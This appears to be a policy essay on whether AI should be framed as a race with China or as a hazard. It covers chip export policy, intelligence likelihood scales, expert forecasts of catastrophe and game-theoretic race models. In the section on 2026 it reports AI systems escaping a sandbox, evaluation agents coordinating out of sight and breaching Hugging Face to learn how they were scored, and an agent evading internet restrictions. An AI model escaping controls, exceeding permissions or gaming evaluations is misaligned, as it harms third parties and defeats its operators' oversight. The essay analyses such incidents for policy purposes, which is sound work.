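Polls suggest that officials were not simply following the public. American hostility toward China fell in 2025, the same year that the White House put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI plan. In a Pew survey that March, 77% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, but only 33% called it an enemy rather than a competitor or partner, down from 42% a year earlier. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans that summer to choose between friendly cooperation with China and actively working to limit its power, 53% chose cooperation, up from 40% in 2024.

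In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against its rivals, so the sponsor is unlikely to have pushed for the finding on safety rules. American strategies reflect the public's wish to lead in AI much better than its wish to keep those rules.

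### Three kinds of hawk

American writers and officials who want to beat China at AI disagree about what that means.

| | What winning means | Policy on chips | View of AI hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny technology | China stays behind | Ban sales, track chips and close loopholes | Mainly what China would do with AI |
| Sell technology | The world runs on American chips and models | Sell widely, with narrow limits | Real, but rules could cost America the race |
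| Lead for safety | America is far enough ahead to set the norms | Extend the lead in computing power | Accidents and loss of control are serious |

Hawks who want to deny technology to China are strongest in Congress. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three of their bills to the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate the chips, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, agree on little else but both support tighter controls.

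David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave the clearest definition of winning the AI race by selling American technology. In a podcast quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he defined victory as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning its chips, software and models. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues for this approach at greater length. The consultancy, which Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien co-founded, calls China a dangerous adversary but complains of "performative anti-China bluster". It argues that broad export controls encourage other countries to build substitutes. Hawks who want to deny China chips would consider it a defeat if, as the consultancy predicts, whoever ends up with the largest AI ecosystem has a significant presence in the Chinese market.

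Drexel, for example, is a hawk who worries about the technology itself. He compares the danger of losing control of AI agents to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread far beyond its targets in Ukraine and did damage in Russia, where it came from. But he thinks public warnings help Beijing, so he advises American diplomats to talk less about risk and pursue AI safety more discreetly. If officials took this advice, they could worry a great deal about loss of control and still publish strategies that barely mention it.

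### The chip sales as a test

If hostility to China drives the race framing, officials should use it less when they become friendlier to China. Trump's chip policy is a useful test because it changed direction several times.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with Biden's export rules. It allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. People in China remember that Britain forced the country to accept opium imports, and Chinese officials soon told companies not to buy the H20.

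In December 2025 Trump approved the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for a 25% charge on sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports a congressional finding that his administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by the end of May. Some were for companies that the Pentagon lists as having military backing.

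Beijing then limited the trade more than Washington did. After a summit with Xi in May 2026, Trump said China "chose not to" approve purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia later made $2.4 billion in licensed sales there in the quarter to late October, while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. If the aim was to make China dependent, it was failing because Chinese leaders had recognised that aim.

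The United States tightened its policy again on 16 November, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. American officials had suspected that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

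The arrangement reflected a split in Trump's cabinet. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite six unnamed sources who said Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and November, and that Lutnick had stalled each time. Lutnick reportedly warned at the November meeting that the restrictions would start a trade war. His department disputes part of this account. But Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

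Shortly before leaving for his third meeting with Xi that year, Trump told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The same week, he suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. After Huang resigned from Nvidia over a scandal, Trump lobbied the company's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

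Through all these changes, Trump and his officials kept describing AI as something America had to win. In the National Security Strategy of late 2025, the administration looks forward to a mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing but still wants American AI and standards to lead the world. If the White House's language stays the same when hostility to China fades, that hostility can't be what sustains it.

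A good objection to this conclusion is that if winning means the world uses American technology, selling chips to China is part of the race and the policy was never friendly. Caputo and Curi report that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling older chips keeps China dependent and discourages it from developing its own. This could explain why Trump approved the H20 and H200 but held back Blackwell. It doesn't explain why he would put off tougher limits to avoid offending Xi, which makes more sense for a president protecting a trade truce. Officials have now used the language of winning to justify banning chip sales, allowing them and taxing them, so it is weak evidence of which China policy they favour.

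Hawkishness may still support the race language indirectly. A president who negotiates with Beijing has reason to sound tough so that hawks in his own party will tolerate the deals. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks the friendly meetings will not change America's basic choice to compete with China. In Congress, hostility to China and the race framing still go together, and the new chip bills would make it harder for any president to separate them.

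### What the hawks get right

Hawks can support their claim that China steals AI technology without exaggerating. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while building ties with Chinese companies. A jury's verdict is much stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation. The conviction is also a reason for better security at American laboratories, which both the race and hazard framings support.

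Hawks' worry about military use is also reasonable. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with deep ties to the armed forces bought H200 chips in October 2026, although the university was on an American export blacklist. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with little human help. But hawks sometimes attribute too much to AI. American Global Strategies cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to break into American infrastructure, as an attack that used AI tools. The campaign was serious, but the American government's public advisory of February 2024 describes hackers using stolen passwords and ordinary software already on their victims' networks.

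The hawks' case for export controls is harder to judge. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. But Beijing has begun protecting Huawei itself by blocking H200 imports, so an export ban would add less protection than Huang suggests, although it would make it harder for Beijing to change course.

The hawkish case most often goes beyond the evidence on the prospect of authoritarian dominance. China uses AI to watch its citizens, and its companies sell surveillance technology abroad. Drexel argues that democracies have no comparable vision for using AI in government, and that American companies often accommodate authoritarian governments or even help them. Those are good reasons to compete for foreign customers and to restrict what American companies sell. Axios summarises a much larger claim, that a decisive Chinese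 advantage in AI would end American economic and military dominance, and perhaps liberal democracy as well. China's surveillance exports are not evidence of such an advantage. A government can track dissidents with cameras and models that are years behind the best, so American companies could reach superintelligence first without making those dissidents any safer.

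## Are catastrophic AI risks too uncertain for security assessments to weigh?

Uncertainty partly explains why security documents treat AI as a race. Officials struggle to rate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and in 2026 they responded most strongly to cyberattacks, the AI hazard for which they had the best evidence. But their methods let them consider unlikely disasters, and they already plan for nuclear war and for diseases nobody has identified. Many also take seriously the idea that a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, which is about as speculative as loss of control.

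### Words for likelihood

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive for American intelligence analysts, assigns a probability range to each term they use for likelihood. "Remote" or "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%, "very unlikely" 5% to 20%, "unlikely" 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, "likely" 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. An analyst who gives a coup a 60% chance of succeeding writes that success is "likely", and readers can look up the range for that word.

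Analysts may also state their confidence, which describes how good their evidence and reasoning are. Two analysts might both judge an invasion unlikely, one with high confidence because she has sources in the army concerned, and the other with low confidence because he is guessing from old photographs. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. According to research from the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive did not define confidence levels, so agencies used them inconsistently.

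The scale handles extreme dangers badly because it goes no lower than 1%. An analyst who estimated a 0.4% chance of AI wiping out humanity would have no approved word for it. If she estimated 4%, she would write "remote", and many readers would stop worrying. Yet a 4% chance of everyone dying is an expected loss of more than 300 million people. The scale's terms describe only likelihood, so she would have to convey the severity some other way.

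An honest analyst would also report low confidence in any judgment about whether a future model will escape its makers' control. Analysts usually reason from past cases, informants and intercepted messages, but no foreign official knows the answer to this question. An editor short of space could easily cut a danger that is both remote and poorly understood.

But the directive does not excuse analysts from discussing loss of control. It says they should examine alternatives especially when "low probability events could produce high-impact results", and should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. An assessment that followed this advice would discuss loss of control and list the developments that would make it more or less likely. In March 2026 Gabbard gave senators one sentence on machines that might act against Americans' interests, and did not say how likely that was.

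### Scores for likelihood and impact

Emergency planners usually multiply or plot a risk's likelihood and impact scores. Britain publishes its scores in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment. Under the method described in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), planners place each risk in one of five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and score its impact from 1 to 5. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. For each risk they score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets the top impact score and a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

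Suppose there were a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years. The chance in any five-year period would be about 0.2%, on the edge of the register's lowest band, so a danger that builds up over decades would look negligible in every edition. Planners might also exclude it as a highly unlikely extreme. If they included human extinction, they would have to give it a 5 for impact, the same as a national power cut, because 5 is the highest score.

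British planners avoid the problem by classing AI as a chronic risk, as they did in 2023. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) said that the register covers discrete emergencies likely to occur within two to five years. Longer-term dangers belong in the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them. This suits a gradual loss of jobs or skills, but a loss of control over AI could happen within days.

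British officials do assess that possibility elsewhere. In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) said in February 2026 that the technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. Eight days later, a minister in that department was asked about preparedness for such scenarios. In a reply also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to research at the AI Security Institute. So officials recorded the danger despite its uncertainty, but it remained outside the scored list that businesses and local planners use.

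That list also includes events without a close precedent, such as a disease nobody has found yet and a "nuclear miscalculation" between countries other than Britain and its allies. To score these, planners can reason from earlier pandemics and the known effects of nuclear weapons, but they have had very little to reason from for loss of control.

### What Congress asked for in 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and then to develop strategies for managing them. The Department of Homeland Security asked a RAND research centre to do the assessment, which covers AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

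*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives fairly precise frequencies for two of these hazards. Geological records suggest that a supereruption occurs about once in 15,000 years, or a roughly 0.2% chance over the Act's 30 years. An asteroid large enough to devastate the planet strikes about once in 10 million years.

The researchers declined to do the same for AI. They call its risks deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the process works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. They also argue that ranking hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed, because astronomers' records of asteroids and guesses about a new technology are such different kinds of evidence. Instead, they described how each hazard might unfold and where people could intervene.

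Using this method, they concluded that AI could make existing dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, either because malicious people use it or because systems fail in ways that operators can't detect or correct. They also listed possible precautions, such as monitoring models after release, keeping the ability to withdraw them, and pausing development until safety measures exist.

They were much more dismissive about AI taking power from humans. They found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years" and described such scenarios as thought exercises in philosophical circles. But the two works they cite for the first claim are an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models gain abilities suddenly, neither of which is about whether people could lose control of AI. The judgement is also hard to reconcile with their warning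 that low confidence is not the same as low probability. Their literature search, run in September 2023, missed almost all of the evidence from models that can act on their own.

The assessment treats recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because one might happen in too many undefined ways. That uncertainty doesn't rule out planning for recovery. British planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent has shut down the grid.

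Nuclear war is an even better comparison. Willis and colleagues report estimates of its likelihood this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%, and they consider the true figure unknowable. Yet they recommend stockpiling food and medicine and planning how to keep the government running. Uncertainty about probability therefore can't be the whole reason for leaving a hazard without a plan. Planning depends more on knowing what the hazard would do, and everyone knows what a nuclear explosion does.

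### What the experts estimate

Researchers have tried to estimate catastrophic AI risk by asking experts. Willis and colleagues cite three surveys of machine learning researchers, whose median estimates of the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome ranged from 2% to 5%. They treat these estimates as evidence of what AI researchers believe, not as a measurement of the risk.

The research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey in late 2023 of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Rendall and colleagues cite it for its forecast of when AI will outperform people, but it also asked about extinction. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group was asked for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and gave a median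 of 10%. Failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first, and the respondents' estimates were evidently not stable.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading one another, but this hardly narrowed the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'. For an AI catastrophe by 2100 that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters.

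The institute tried again with 22 people it chose because they disagreed, and published the results in 2024. After eight weeks of discussion, the gap between their views was still very large.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 352 researchers, 2016 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of AI | 5% |
| 296 researchers, 2019 | Similar question | 2% |
| 559 researchers, 2022 | Same question as in 2016 | 5% |
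| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2024 study | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts, 2024 study | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |

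Both groups' forecasts have weaknesses. People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks, which may raise the experts' figures. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record on questions about human extinction.

Comparing forecasts with events in 2025 did not settle which group to believe. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI reached that level in July 2025. Although the superforecasters were further off, participants who did better on such short-term questions did not hold clearly different views about extinction.

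### How the ranking flips

A spread this wide can reverse an official's priorities. Suppose she compares two dangers over the rest of the century. Falling behind China in AI has a 30% chance and would mean a loss of 50 units. An AI catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and she takes its probability, p, from the forecasters. The losses and the 30% are invented for illustration. The expected loss from falling behind is 0.3 × 50 = 15, and the expected loss from a catastrophe is 1,000p, which is greater than 15 whenever p is above 1.5%.

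| Whose estimate she uses | p | Expected loss from AI catastrophe | Larger danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2024 | 0.12% | 1.2 | Falling behind |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 3.8 | Falling behind |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 30 | AI catastrophe |
| Concerned experts, 2024 | 20% | 200 | AI catastrophe |

She could defend either framing by choosing her forecasters, and her choice of which losses to count matters just as much. Willis and colleagues describe a utilitarian view that counts everyone who might yet be born, perhaps 80 trillion people, about 10,000 times the number alive today. If she multiplied the loss from an AI catastrophe by 10,000, the catastrophe would rank first at any probability above 0.00015%, far below every estimate in the table. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom they quote, objected that such reasoning creates a "dictatorship of future generations over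 the present one". If she believed that Chinese dominance would last for centuries, she might have to enlarge that loss too.

Money can also be better spent on the smaller danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her budget could either cut the chance of falling behind by a third, saving 5 units, or cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, saving 100p. She should then spend it on the catastrophe only if p is above 5%. At the AI experts' 3%, she should spend it on the race, even though the catastrophe is the greater danger.

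Officials don't know how much their spending would achieve. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about possible measures because the effectiveness of those measures remains uncertain. This uncertainty is a better reason for caution about spending than doubt about the probability of catastrophe alone, but it is also a reason to fund research that would reduce it.

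### A rival's victory is speculative too

The main objection to the uncertainty explanation is that officials don't apply the same standard to the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage. No country has ever gained one through AI, and doing so would take four steps, from AI taking over AI research to the leader forcing its rivals to stop. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all four would be about 6%, which is within the range of estimates for an AI catastrophe. That figure is only an illustration, and no survey on decisive advantage is as well known as those on extinction.

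Experts also dispute the individual steps. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others who expect spies to erode any lead. Yet Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that American policymakers saw almost no point in formal talks with China on AI governance because they regarded AI as a winner-takes-all race.

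The objection is weaker against officials who worry about ordinary competition. They can count China's chips, test its models and see its drones, and many countries have lost wars to better-equipped rivals. A 30% chance of falling behind in this way is a normal intelligence judgement. But this evidence concerns a modest danger, and some officials use it to support claims about a much larger one. By the same reasoning, each test in which a model evaded its controls would count as evidence about loss of control.

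### Blame, precedent and enemies

Officials may treat speculation about a Chinese breakthrough differently from speculation about loss of control because of who would blame them for a mistake. The intelligence standards grew out of failures. According to the National Intelligence University's research, Congress demanded better handling of uncertainty after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. An analyst who missed a Chinese breakthrough could expect similar congressional hearings. If she warned about loss of control and nothing happened for ten years, she would get little credit for prudence.

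However, fear of blame doesn't always lead officials to warn about enemies. Analysts were publicly punished for missing one threat in 2001 and for exaggerating another in Iraq, so a cautious official has reason to fear both errors. This explains why officials stick to dangers their colleagues already accept, but not how a Chinese lead in superintelligence became one of those dangers.

Precedent helps more, because officials can picture a worse version of something they have already seen. Criminals and foreign agencies were breaking into computers long before AI could help them, so AI-assisted hacking is easy to imagine. Before 2026, officials had seen no comparable case of AI agents acting against their operators outside a laboratory. But precedents don't guarantee planning. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that American leaders could foresee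 many of the forces behind the 2001 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those events might take.

The British register includes floods, heatwaves and pandemics, even though they involve no enemy. Chinese officials also seem to have found loss of control too remote, although they had an obvious enemy in mind. When American diplomats raised runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic and turned to export controls, according to four participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China regarded the subject as "a bit abstract". This fits the explanation that such risks are too uncertain to weigh, though the delegation also had a tactical reason to change the subject.

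### What changed in 2026

If uncertainty keeps hazards out of security policy, each hazard should get more attention as evidence for it appears. Claude Mythos Preview provided such evidence about cyberattacks in April 2026, because engineers could check the flaws it had found. According to the Los Angeles Times, shared alarm about the model led Trump's officials to explore an emergency channel with Beijing. Those officials had shown little interest when Sullivan recommended during the transition that they continue the AI dialogue. The June order on testing models' hacking skills did not cover testing whether models can be controlled, although Mythos had also escaped from its sandbox.

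The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came much closer to loss of control. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the company's systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

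The agents were behind the breach, not a foreign government or criminal. Loss of control means that AI acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. The agents met the first condition, but OpenAI could still stop them. It took OpenAI until 20 July to conclude that they were probably responsible. British officials published their 2026 register on 14 July, the day after the attack ended and two days before Hugging Face disclosed it, and still listed AI among the chronic risks.

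On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got round internet restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools.

Washington responded to these failures more slowly and mildly than it did to Mythos. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The voluntary practices from CAISI, the NSA and CISA address the kind of failure that happened in July.

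The most prominent response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures fit the hazard framing because they address failures inside American companies. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Trump called it "morally binding". It relies on the companies to supervise themselves, unlike the June order on cyber risks, which required federal agencies to design tests and meet deadlines.

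The breach probably wasn't the only cause of the accord. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace earlier that month, and the White House may have seen voluntary audits as an easy alternative. Even so, a hazard that RAND's researchers had treated as a thought exercise in 2024 was now the subject of a presidential ceremony. This is good evidence that concrete incidents can prompt officials to act.

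Hazards without such incidents gained less attention. No comparable case of biological misuse became public in 2026, and the June order did not cover that danger. Later initiatives also returned to more familiar concerns. The Justice Department's task force focused on deliberate misuse, and the Super Intelligence Force focused on keeping America ahead.

Uncertainty therefore explains which hazards officials act on better than it explains their goals. After a summer of control failures, officials asked companies for audits but kept their goal of leading in AI. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

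## Why would racing make an AI catastrophe more likely, and why might it not?

Racing would make an AI catastrophe more likely if developers could gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and most formal models of technology races assume they can. Racing might make a catastrophe less likely if a careful country won a long lead and used it to work on safety. Many supporters and critics of racing accept both points but disagree about how long a lead would last, how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and whether a rival would race anyway.

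### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the risk of disaster then depends only on that team's precautions. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

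A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and μ. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a weak team can win by skimping on safety when μ is small.

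Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues think real AI research is close to this, because laboratories know their own resources but not how hard the problem is. Both teams start with a safety level of 0.9. If one team cuts its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.009. The cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams make the cut.

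The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where the harm to a team from another small cut would equal the benefit. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team's expected value is 0.25, half of what it would be if both had kept to total safety.

With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), capped at 1. Halving enmity in the example therefore reduces the chance of disaster to zero. Raising the number of teams to five instead increases it to 80%.

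If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. It sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a team that is 0.3 ahead when e is 1 sets its safety at 0.3, because the runner-up could then catch up only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and half the enmity, the leader sets its safety at 0.6.

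The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More enmity never lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If μ is 4 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

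The most surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing are at least as safe as the others in every row of the table. A strong team that knows its rival is just behind has more reason to cut corners than one that doesn't know how close its rival is.

All of this depends on precautions slowing development, which Armstrong and colleagues assume without trying to prove. If systems that people could control were also quicker to build or much more useful, teams would take precautions in order to win. The AI Action Plan makes a similar assumption about control and usefulness when it argues that understanding AI better would make it more useful for defence. The model also leaves out negotiation, second chances after a bad decision, and any government that can impose rules on every team.

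### What later models change

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that learn about a technology over time and decide when to deploy it. They find that better safety research can raise the risk. In an invented example, a state might deploy a weaker version of an AI system with a 10% chance of disaster because the powerful version has a 40% chance. If researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 20%, the state might switch to it, doubling the chance of disaster even though the technology has become safer. Drivers who speed up because their car has better brakes make the same kind of adjustment.

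Once the powerful version is safe enough, however, further safety improvements reduce the risk. This point comes sooner between bitter enemies, because they would probably have deployed the powerful version anyway. The result therefore doesn't count against safety research in an intense race, where such research is most likely to help.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that the most dangerous competitor can be the one slightly behind. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level can win without neglecting safety. But a capable state that is hostile to the leader and can win only by neglecting safety has good reason to do so, and the risk falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used human players, partly supports this. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and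 players also reacted to their opponent's last move. People playing a simplified game are only weak evidence about governments, but the result suggests that the models' logic doesn't require perfectly rational players.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revise the finding about knowledge. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. On balance, the race is safer when states share this information than when each knows only its own capability, unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small advantage almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins. Threat inflation can also increase the risk directly, since Emery-Xu, Park and Trager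 note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so make the race more dangerous.

Other researchers have modelled whether states would race at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and "pausing", which here means developing more slowly with no such risk, and a state that pauses can still win.

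To each state, a safe win is worth 1, a loss to the rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Suppose neither state is ahead, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built and what it would take. A pause by both states can be stable if C is at least 1.6, meaning that each thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A state would pause even against a racing rival only if C were at least 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, so the outcome depends on trust. If W falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9.

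The assumption that pausing is perfectly safe favours pausing, and the 15% comes from surveys about AI in general, not from a comparison of racing with pausing. Two of the researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. But their formulas show what would have to be true for racing to be rational.

A 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, combines the two dilemmas, according to Roussel and colleagues. It considers what states earn from their investment before AGI, what they believe a race would cost, and when they expect AGI to arrive. A country that profits from each new model has a reason to keep racing even if it fears the outcome.

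### How framing could change the risk

Framing matters in these models because states act on what they believe about losing, catastrophe and their rival. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, losing to a rival lowers a state's payoff by W, and going from a safe win to a catastrophe lowers it by 1 + C. Armstrong and colleagues' enmity is the ratio of these two losses, W/(1 + C). The race framing raises enmity by making a rival's victory seem worse, while the hazard framing lowers it by making a catastrophe seem worse.

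In the two-team example, suppose both teams believe they would lose everything if the other team won, so W is 1. If they also believe that a catastrophe would be no worse than that, C is 0, enmity is 1, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they instead believe that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, C is 1, enmity falls to 0.5, and both teams take every safety precaution, even though the technology is the same.

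Whether a state should race also depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. If neither state races, each gets a payoff of 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least about 89% sure that its rival is racing. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, it should race if it thought its rival was more likely than not to be racing.

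A mistaken belief can start a security dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3, and American officials wrongly think there is a 60% chance that China is racing, so they start to race. Chinese officials had planned to hold back, but they can now get 1 by racing or 0 by not racing, so they race as well. The Americans then take this as evidence that they were right.

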